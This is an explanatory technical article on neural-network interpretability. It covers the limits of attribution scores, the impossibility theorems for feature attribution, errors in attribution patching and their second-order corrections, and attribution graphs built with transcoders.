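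The last function, a + b − 2ab, is an exclusive "or", which outputs 1 if exactly one name is present. On the straight path from the baseline, the slope in each input falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so integrated gradients give both inputs a score of 0. Yet removing either name raises the output from 0 to 1, and a researcher who deleted the connections because they scored 0 would destroy the function. The gradient and ablation both detect the dependence here, but they miss it in min(1, a + b), where integrated gradients detect it.

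### The argument in general

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that explanation methods applied after training generally explain decisions by sensitivity or importance, not by the mechanism that computes the answer. This is true of attribution scores.

1. A score depends on the values or slopes of the function f at certain points. For the input (1, 1), the scores in the table use the point itself, the two points with one name removed, and the straight line from the baseline.
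2. For d upstream activations, a score gives d numbers per input.
3. Whatever f is, there is another term that one can add to it without changing its values or slopes at the points in question.
4. One can multiply that term by any constant. Infinitely many functions therefore have the same scores, and elsewhere they can differ by any amount.

The third premise carries most of the weight, so it should have an example. The term ab(a − b)² is zero when either name is missing. Its value and both its slopes are also zero wherever a = b, which includes the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For every constant c, the function

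ab + c · ab(a − b)²

therefore has the same gradient, ablation effects and integrated gradients at (1, 1) as the plain product. At a = 1, b = 1/2 it equals 1/2 + c/8, which is 0 for c = −4 and 1 for c = 4. A score that also used second derivatives would reveal the extra term, but replacing the exponent 2 with 4 would hide it again.

Probably no trained network contains such a contrived term, but ruling it out requires an assumption, beyond the scores themselves, about which functions are plausible.

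A better objection is that no finite set of observations determines a function, so a functional description that has passed a thousand tests can still fail the next one. This is correct, but a description gives a rule that predicts the next result, so the next test can refute it. The scores 1/2 and 1/2 can't be refuted this way, because they are equally compatible with an output of 0 and an output of 1 for Michael Smith.

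The researcher also has the weights and can run the network on any input, and so can study the function directly. The argument limits only what the researcher can infer from the scores alone.

### Assumptions that close the gap

If f is linear, the scores do determine it. The gradient is then the list of weights, and dividing an integrated gradient or an ablation effect by the activation's distance from its baseline gives the same weight. If the activation is at its baseline, that division is 0/0 and only the gradient gives the weight. If we assume linearity and start from the integrated gradients in the table, we get (a + b)/2 for each of the first four functions. This predicts 1/2 for a single name, which is wrong for three of them. The Google DeepMind team tested linearity directly for one real mapping by comparing athletes' names, and the mapping was clearly not linear.

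*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different problem with the linear case. Many scores reduce to the model's weights in this case, so they assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose x_1 is a signal plus noise, x_2 is the same noise alone, and the model computes x_1 − x_2. Then x_2 gets a weight of −1 although it contains no information about the signal. This weight is correct as a functional description, because the model does subtract x_2, but it misleads someone who wants to learn about the data from the model.

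Knowing the form of f can also be enough to determine it. If the researcher knows that f is a single ReLU neuron, ReLU(w_1·a + w_2·b + c), and that it is active, the gradient (1, 1) gives both weights, and the output of 1 then gives c = −1. If the researcher instead believes that f is a multiple of ab, the same numbers give f = ab, so the answer depends on the assumed form. If the neuron is off, the gradient is zero and gives neither weight.

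Integrated gradients leave a gap even when the form is known. Every neuron of the form

ReLU(w·a + w·b + 1 − 2w), with w at least 1/2,

gets 1/2 and 1/2. With w = 1/2 this is the average, and with w = 1 it is the full-name neuron. With w = 10 it is a neuron so strict that it stays off even at a = b = 0.9, where the average gives 0.9. In a real network, the architecture does supply the form, so a researcher can often use this route for features one step apart. For features several layers apart, the form contains all the parameters in between, and a few scores can't determine those.

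The remaining option is to collect scores on many inputs. By completeness, the integrated gradients on each input add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a full record of them contains the input-output table for those inputs. Running the model produces the same table with less computation. The table also does not determine f at inputs between those listed, unless one assumes something about how f behaves there. For example, the neuron and the product give the same outputs on all four binary inputs.

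Averaging over the dataset then discards most of this information. Suppose the four combinations of names are equally common. The exclusive "or" has a root-mean-square score of 1/2 for each input, and so does the linear function 0.71(a + b), up to rounding. But when both names are present, the exclusive "or" outputs 0 and the linear function outputs about 1.4.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this argument for model inputs, such as a loan applicant's income. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one input x_j moves by up to δ and the others stay fixed. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with x_j or that it falls.

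The two measures of success are specificity, the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that fit the true hypothesis. Any guess that ignores the model has rates that add up to 1. For example, a coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. By the theorem, the two rates never add up to more than 1 when the attribution method is complete and linear.

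The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if f is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.
- The input x_j is continuous, and the baseline lies more than δ away from it. If the baseline is a distribution, some of it has to lie outside that neighbourhood.
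- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to contain functions that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near x_j and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The proof is easiest to follow with one input. Let x = 1, with baseline 0 and δ = 0.2. Completeness alone makes the score f(1) − f(0). Suppose one function starts at 1, falls to 0.8 at x = 0.8, and then rises with slope 1, returning to 1 at x = 1. Another starts at 1, rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8, and then falls with slope −1, also returning to 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 0, although one rises throughout the neighbourhood and the other falls. One can combine any local behaviour with any score by changing the function's slope outside the neighbourhood. For several inputs, the proof adds functions of this kind and uses linearity to keep their scores separate.

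These counterexamples contain no interactions between inputs. The two-name table showed that scores don't determine how inputs combine. The theorem shows that a complete score may not even determine which way the output moves when a single input changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attribution scores fail on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that bear on this. One is a result for the simple functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, where they claim the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. This claim is too strong as stated, because the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline has mean zero. With a baseline fixed at 0.8 and n = 2, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

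The experiments are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way the output moved and whether it was unusually sensitive to the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

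The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their scores give the weights. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. Running the model repeatedly can also detect effects. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs that change by up to 5%, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

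Another possible remedy is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result in which attribution to single inputs fails for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also reports a positive result for attribution to groups. In the example with the two names, a joint score of 1 for the pair would avoid the arbitrary split into halves, but it would still be the same for all four functions that share the scores 1/2 and 1/2.

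### Do the theorems apply to hidden layers?

The proof doesn't require x to be an input to the whole model. We can let x be the activations of a hidden layer and f the map from those activations to a downstream activation, and then check the conditions again.

The condition on the baseline is usually not a problem. A sparse feature with an activation of 5 and a baseline of 0 meets it for any δ below 5. Strictly, the theorem requires a baseline inside the range of possible values, and 0 is at the edge, but the construction works there too. The theorem doesn't cover a feature that is inactive on the given input, because its activation equals its baseline.

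Whether the class of functions is rich enough depends on what lies between the two activations. A purely linear path is too restrictive, and the scores determine its weights. A single ReLU neuron isn't flexible enough either, but a whole MLP layer is. It can compute the rising function from the proof, 1 − 0.25·ReLU(x) + 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8), with two neurons and a constant, and the falling counterpart also takes two neurons. The result therefore holds for features separated by at least one MLP layer.

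The exception is the variant that Bushnaq and colleagues use, where the bias also starts at zero and the scores for a ReLU layer equal gradient times activation. Dividing by the activation gives the current slope, which describes how the output responds to small changes. The theorem doesn't apply here because treating the bias this way limits the possible functions to those whose output scales by the same factor as the layer's inputs, bias included. The theorem also doesn't cover the root-mean-square scores, since they aren't complete, but the example with 0.71(a + b) shows that they don't identify the function either.

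### Scores as a search tool

None of this counts against scores as measures of strength, and advocates of scores don't always claim more. In a reply to a comment on their post, Apollo Research write that they wanted a well-founded measure of how "strongly" two features interact, "[n]ot a description of what the interaction is doing computationally". They wanted to use it to find modules, which are groups of features with few connections to the rest of the network. They concede that averaging over data loses information about what an interaction does, but think it needn't lose information about strength, because strength is a single number.

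Bushnaq and colleagues searched for modules with a method that does not depend on the function the network computes from its features, so it does no harm here that scores leave the function underdetermined. They took the logarithm of each connection's average score, relative to the smallest connection that the network needed to stay accurate. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the features so that connections within groups were stronger than expected from the features' overall connectedness. Replacing an "and" in the network with an "or" of the same average strength would leave the modules unchanged. The group calls its module search a first proof of concept.

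Scores are also useful for working out the function. A functional description starts with a list of inputs, and two layers with 1,000 features each have a million candidate pairs. A non-zero integrated gradient proves that the downstream feature depends on the upstream one, because a feature on which f doesn't depend always scores zero. A zero score doesn't prove independence, since both inputs to the exclusive "or" score zero at (1, 1). But each input scores 1 when it occurs alone, so a search over varied data would find them both. It is hard to think of a method that would list the inputs with less computation.

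Current practice treats scores this way. *Mechanist* (2026) lists methods for finding a circuit, including EAP-IG, which assigns a gradient-based score to every connection, and ACDC, which prunes connections by intervention. It also recommends reporting the approximation error of attribution results.

The usual criterion for choosing among the circuits a search finds is faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's when activations from other prompts replace all signals from outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness gave the same answer as the full model less often on unseen prompts.

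Some disagreement is expected because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. In a separate experiment with hand-edited circuits on the same tasks, the wrong choice reduced agreement by only 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

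The choice of replacement activations strongly affects how well faithfulness ranks edited pairs. On a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the edited pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. A functional description that specifies the inputs for which a component's rule holds would indicate this risk, whereas a strength measured on normal inputs does not.

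## How closely gradient scores match real interventions

An attribution score can be exactly right about strength without showing what the function is, as with all the scores for the two-name functions. A score can also be wrong about strength, in which case patching or ablating the activation has a different effect from the one predicted from the gradient. Researchers can easily check for this error on a small scale by running the intervention and comparing the two effects.

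### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used edge attribution patching (EAP) to score every connection between attention heads and MLPs. EAP averages each connection's score over many prompt pairs and keeps the k connections with the largest scores as the circuit. It estimates the effect of inserting corrupted activations into the clean run, so it uses the clean run's gradient. The other studies in this section also insert corrupted activations into the clean run, except when they ablate.

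The established alternative was ACDC, which measures each connection with a real patch and therefore takes far more forward passes. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the circuits better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

Syed and colleagues then compared the scores with real patches on one of the tasks, in which a small model completes Python documentation. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects about twofold. The slope doesn't show this, because scatter alone can produce it. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02 and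 the estimates vary about as much as the true effects.

The worst outliers were real overestimates, though. When the researchers gradually moved one connection's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then levelled off. The gradient score extends the initial slope in a straight line, so it overestimates the total change, as it did for min(1, x).

Scores this inaccurate can still find circuits, because choosing a circuit only requires the important connections to score higher than the rest. Suppose three connections have a true effect of 1 and two have none, and the estimates are 1, 1, 5, 0 and 0. The R² is only 0.38, but the top three are correct. The benchmark also compared both methods with circuits that people had found, not with patching effects, and Syed and colleagues point out that those circuits are imperfect. A method can therefore do well on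 the benchmark while estimating patching effects badly. In their experiment, running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained worked better than using EAP alone.

EAP doesn't work with every metric. The KL divergence between the patched and original outputs is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the clean run is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

### Missed components

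Overestimates are fairly harmless if the researcher patches the top candidates afterwards. Underestimates are worse because the researcher won't check components with low scores. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for these false negatives in models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two causes. One is saturated attention, where the softmax puts so much weight on one position that its gradient is almost zero.

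The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the component's score is almost zero. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. Three of the most serious false negatives that this fixed had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effect. Cancellation explains the first two but not the third, which had no direct effect to cancel.

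Kramár and colleagues use gradients only to decide the order in which to patch components. They also patch random groups of the components they haven't checked, which gives a statistical limit on how large an effect they may have missed.

### Averaging slopes along a path

Averaging the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted activations should help with curves that level off. What the average measures depends on whether one component moves or several move together. If only one moves, the average slope times the distance converges to that component's true patching effect as the number of points grows, but each component needs its own set of passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the total for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at 10,240 backward passes per prompt, with ten points per head.

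EAP-IG, the version most circuit researchers use, takes only ten backward passes for the whole model. Because it moves all components together, it doesn't estimate the effect of a single patch, even with infinitely many integration points. Similarly, the full-name neuron's integrated gradients differ from its ablation effects.

Zhang and Wang compared EAP with EAP-IG on a public circuit benchmark, using six combinations of model and task. EAP-IG circuits recovered more of the model's performance in all six. On the John and Mary task with GPT-2, for instance, EAP-IG scored 1.83 on this measure and EAP scored 1.19. EAP-IG circuits matched the full model's behaviour more closely in three combinations and less closely in the other three, which all used Gemma-2-2B.

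### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own method uses curvature to correct the estimate. Let M be the output metric, a the clean activation and δ the change that the patch makes. Then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The left side is the true patching effect, and ∇M · δ is the attribution patching score. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, and Φ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the path, |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

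If M = x³ and x moves from 1 to 2, the true effect on M is 7. The slope at x = 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3. The second derivative there is 6, so the second-order correction adds ½ · 6 = 3, which brings the estimate to 6 and leaves an error of 1.

The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the correction needs only its product with δ. A researcher gets this Hessian-vector product by computing the gradient and then differentiating it in the direction δ. With this product included, the whole calculation takes about 2.8 or 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

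For large patches, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. With two steps, the estimate for x³ is 6.75, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25. In general, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The same quantities give a warning sign. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

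reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

For x³ it is 3/3 = 1, which warns that the error may be as large as the estimate. The actual error is 4/3 of the estimate. (Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate.)

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For attention heads, the median error of attribution patching was 4 to 7%, and one correction step reduced it by 72 to 90%. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function, the median error was 33 to 35%, and one step reduced it by 56 to 67%.

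These medians cover all components, including many that have little effect. The errors are larger for the five heads with the largest true effects, which a researcher would most want to get right. The table gives the mean error for these five heads as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
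| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, completing a year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

For Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, applying the correction in one step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation. Using five steps removed most of that increase. On factual prompts, the correction barely helped, and errors of 32 to 64% remained across the five models tested with five steps.

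Moving one head at a time and averaging its slopes should converge to the true effect, but with ten points the error on Pythia-410M's factual prompts was still 64%. On the same model's John and Mary task, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Curvature is unlikely to explain an error that doesn't shrink with more points. Some of the error may come from a mismatch between the estimates and the reference measurements, which no derivative-based correction would remove.

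The correction had a modest effect on circuits overall but a large effect on a few heads. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranks seventh by true effect on the John and Mary task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. One correction step moved it up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 had flagged its estimate as suspect. But the correlation between the full estimated ranking and the true one stayed at 0.57. On GPT-2's year task, five correction steps raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the circuit benchmark, the five-step method beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six cases.

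The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many acceptable ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. That is good enough for choosing which components to patch, since a false positive adds one forward pass.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their work focuses on changes to a single token and on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their error bound applies to one component at a time, not to effects that build up across layers. They also note that accurate scores for individual components don't show that a circuit is complete or free of superfluous parts.

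### Where the curvature comes from

If a neuron's own activation function caused most of the error, there would be no need to differentiate through the whole network. Write z for the neuron's pre-activation, f for its activation function and G for everything downstream, so that M = G(f(z)). The chain rule gives

M″ = G′ · f″ + G″ · (f′)²

The first part is the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, f″, multiplied by the downstream slope. The second is the curvature of the rest of the network, M″. Zhang and Wang found that M″ was 2 to 66 times larger in magnitude than f″ across three model families. The correlation between the two was 0.04, so the local curvature is practically no help in predicting the network's. When they corrected with f″ alone, the error rose above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream.

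The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because f″ alone leaves out the factor G′, which varies between neurons and would weaken the correlation even if all the curvature were local. Another of their results suggests that local curvature matters a great deal for neurons. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect, but only the estimate for the earlier patch requires a linear approximation of f. On Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, so most of the error for these neurons seems to come from f itself. For attention heads, the conclusion is sound, since Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs and any curvature has to be downstream.

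### Interactions between components

The second-order terms so far correct the score of a single component. Mixed second derivatives involve two components and measure how the effect of changing one depends on the other, which individual scores don't capture.

If f = ab and a = b = 1, both slopes are 1, so attribution patching correctly predicts that removing either input (setting it to 0) lowers the output by 1. The second derivative in a alone is zero, so the prediction for removing a needs no second-order correction. For removing both inputs, the sum of the two scores gives a predicted drop of 2, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b is 1, and multiplying it by the two changes, −1 and −1, adds 1 back to the predicted output, which corrects the error.

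A non-zero mixed term says that the two effects don't simply add up. Outright removal can reveal the same thing without derivatives, through the difference

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The table compares the two measures on the five functions of two names from the previous section.

| Function | Mixed derivative at (1, 1) | Interaction from removal |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 |
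| ab | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | −1 |
| a + b − 2ab | −2 | −2 |

Measuring the interaction by removal distinguishes "and" from "or", which integrated gradients could not do. It doesn't distinguish the neuron from the product, because they differ only at partial activations. The mixed derivative distinguishes those two, but it misses the interaction in the neuron and in min(1, a + b) because both functions are linear near (1, 1). A mixed derivative of zero at one point therefore doesn't prove that the effects are additive.

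A non-zero value doesn't determine the function either. A variant of the earlier counterexample adds c · ab(a − b)⁴ to the plain product, with c non-zero. This leaves the slopes and second derivatives at (1, 1) unchanged but changes the output at points such as a = 1, b = 1/2.

Zhang and Wang name the mixed terms but don't compute them, and estimate that computing them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. It should take only n products, because the product for one component gives its mixed terms with all the others. For 1,000 features, this is feasible on a handful of prompts.

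Mixed terms can also get into individual scores by accident. Zhang and Wang attribute their method's speed on large models to using one product for all components at once, but such a product adds each component's mixed terms to that component's correction. For the function ab, it would change the correct score of −1 for removing a to −0.5, the same size as the integrated gradient. Zhang and Wang avoided this on the circuit benchmark by computing a separate correction for each connection. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give each component's change a random sign so that the mixed terms cancel on average.

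### Low gradients and redundant components

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports that components with low gradients can be essential and those with high gradients can be dispensable. The models were tiny, with four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs). Ye trained them from scratch to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 integers, then tested them on lists of 8 to 11. The study covers nine trained models for reversal and ten for sorting.

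Ye's gradient measure is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, a common guide for deciding what to prune. It doesn't involve the component's activation, so it is also not an attribution score in the sense used so far. Its rank correlation with the ablation effect averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting model.

Ye then removed two "heroes", components that rank much higher by ablation than by gradient, and two "bloats", which have the opposite mismatch. In the reversal models, removing heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, and removing bloats lowered it by 10.1. Some difference was to be expected, since Ye had selected the heroes partly for their large ablation effects. In the sorting models, however, removing bloats had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 25.4 points compared with 13.9 for heroes.

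Redundancy explains the reversal. Removing one bloat from a sorting model caused an average drop of 3.1 points, but removing a model's bloats together caused a drop of 43.8. Each model had about 3.5 of these heads, so adding up their separate effects would predict a drop of about 11 points, and the combined damage is probably closer to four times what the individual results predict. Ye puts it at 14 times, using the average for a single head as the prediction. The pattern resembles min(1, a + b), where removing one input changes nothing and removing both takes the output to zero.

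Single ablations also miss this redundancy. These components seemed nearly irrelevant when removed one at a time, but they ranked high by gradient and mattered as a group. The study is a good argument for removing components in groups as well as singly. It is weak evidence about gradient times activation, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models.

### Where gradients and ablations agree

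Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and uses gradients to decide which are active on an input. Its developers also tried ablating the components one at a time and noticed little difference from using gradients, though mostly on a small, hand-built model. They expected plain gradients to be inadequate for larger models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says the method proved too sensitive to its settings and needed too much compute to scale, which led to a successor.

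The evidence of agreement is stronger for sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2, and the correlation between attribution patching and the true effects was at least 0.9996. The agreement is probably this close because a single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, and the leading error shrinks with the square of the patch size. Replacing a whole head output or a neuron's pre-activation is often a much larger change. The result covers one small model and one task, but it suggests that attribution patching may often measure effect strength well enough for sparse features without correction.

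For larger components, some exact measurements are still worth making. In a small example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors on a prompt tended to have the same sign and recurred on other prompts of the same task, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove them.

One correction method patches 256 neurons per layer, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because they have the largest estimates. It then uses the median error in the sample to correct the estimates for all the unpatched neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the mean error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Taking the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of the sample increased the error in eight of nine settings, because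 those neurons' errors aren't typical.

Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual prompts, but increased it by 52% for one model on the John and Mary task. The two papers share authors, so these results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

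## Linear paths and attribution graphs

Attribution patching needs correcting because most routes through a transformer contain a nonlinear step. On a route without one, there is nothing to correct. Suppose a downstream value h is a weighted sum of upstream activations plus a constant:

h = w_1 · a_1 + … + w_d · a_d + b

The weights and the constant are then a complete functional description of h. Measured from a baseline of zero, the score of a_j is w_j · a_j. The activations don't interact, so the effect of removing two of them is exactly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

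For a linear function, dividing a score by its non-zero activation gives the weight. The score alone does not determine the weight, because a score of 6 could be a weight of 2 times an activation of 3, or a weight of 0.5 times an activation of 12. If the activation rises by 1, h rises by 2 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

### Making a transformer linear on one prompt

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, makes this simple relation hold for features. Ameisen and colleagues rewrite the model's computation on a single prompt so that the only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds. They call the result the local replacement model.

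| Nonlinear part of the original | What the local replacement model has instead |
|---|---|
| MLP layers | A cross-layer transcoder, plus an error term for each layer and token position |
| Attention patterns | The patterns that the original model computed on this prompt |
| Normalisation divisors | The divisors from the same run |

A transcoder feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream at its layer, or zero if that product is not above a threshold. The feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer whose MLP output it contributes to.

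Transcoders remove the MLP's neurons from the path between two features. The benefit, as Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, is that the weight between an upstream feature and a transcoder feature stays the same on every input, as long as the attention pattern doesn't change.

Freezing attention patterns and normalisation makes them linear, but the graph then can't show why a head attended to one token and not another, or how a feature affects the scale of everything else in the residual stream. Not all of the normalisation has to be frozen. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applied circuit tracing to image generators, let layer normalisation recompute its mean, a linear step, and fixed only the divisor.

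The error term is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. The researchers compute it once on the prompt and add it as a constant, so every activation and logit matches the original model exactly.

### The weight of an edge

Each edge, or connection, in an attribution graph has a score from this linearised model. To derive the score, we consider a source feature and a later target feature at the same token position, ignoring attention for now.

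1. The source adds a · d to the stream, where a is its activation and d its decoder vector.
2. Normalisation divides the stream by σ, which stays fixed at its value on this prompt. The source's part is now a · d / σ.
3. The target takes the dot product of the normalised stream with its encoder vector e. The source therefore contributes a · (d · e) / σ to the target's input.

The edge weight is w = (d · e) / σ, and the score is a · w. For example, let d = (1, 2) and e = (2, −0.5), so that d · e = 2 − 1 = 1. On two prompts with different divisors and activations, this gives

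| | d · e | Divisor | Edge weight | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The score is six times larger on prompt A, although the stored parameters are the same. The divisor accounts for a factor of two and the activation for a factor of three. So even the edge weight is a slope that holds on one prompt rather than a fixed property of the two features.

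The general formula has to allow for several decoder vectors and for attention. With its pattern frozen, an attention head acts on a vector as a fixed matrix, A(i,j) · W_V · W_O. A route from source to target may pass through heads in several layers or stay in the residual stream, and its effect is the product of its steps. Let J_ℓ be the matrix that adds up all routes from layer ℓ to the target, divisors included. Then

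score = a · Σ_ℓ (d_ℓ · J_ℓ · e)

where d_ℓ is the decoder vector for layer ℓ, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target.

J_ℓ is the Jacobian of the model with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. A single backward pass from a target gives its edges from all sources, without listing the paths between them. Each edge score is gradient times activation, which is exact for this model because it is linear between features. Tracing a whole graph takes one backward pass per target, which is slow for images. Mazur and colleagues capped each graph at 1,000 passes, or about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU.

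The scores of all incoming edges, plus a constant for the biases, add up to the target's input before its threshold, but they don't add up in the same way to its activation after the threshold. Suppose a target receives 1.5 from one feature, 0.6 from a token embedding, −0.4 from an error term and 0.3 from biases, for a total of 2.0. If its threshold is 1.8, removing the embedding's contribution lowers the total to 1.4 and switches the target off, so the activation falls by 2.0 although the edge score is 0.6.

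Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the first "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". Shares above 100% are possible because other contributions are negative. At "3", for example, a feature for the earlier closing bracket suppresses the in-bracket feature. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution went through a single attention head.

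### Error nodes

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace influence back past it. Error nodes also guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces the original model exactly on the prompt, however poor the transcoder is. If a transcoder returned zero on every input, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs.

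Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and embeddings, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the embeddings to the output without passing through an error node. On one prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With the same number of features in separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

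These scores vary a lot with the input. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs for image features, features carried 46% of the target's input and error nodes carried 30%. Part of the error nodes' share came from cutting the tracing short.

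*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights but kept the old transcoder, which had been trained to imitate the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score dropped by about 0.3, while completeness dropped by only about 0.06. The scores hardly changed on prompts about other facts. The features no longer described how the model produced the edited answer, but the error nodes made up the difference, so checking only that the activations matched would not have revealed the problem.

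### Why an exact match isn't enough

The transcoder can use a different mechanism from the MLP even when the error term is zero. Suppose an MLP contains the full-name neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), and the transcoder has learned (a + b)/2. Both give 1 on "Michael Jordan", so the error is zero, but with only one of the names the neuron gives 0 and the transcoder gives 1/2.

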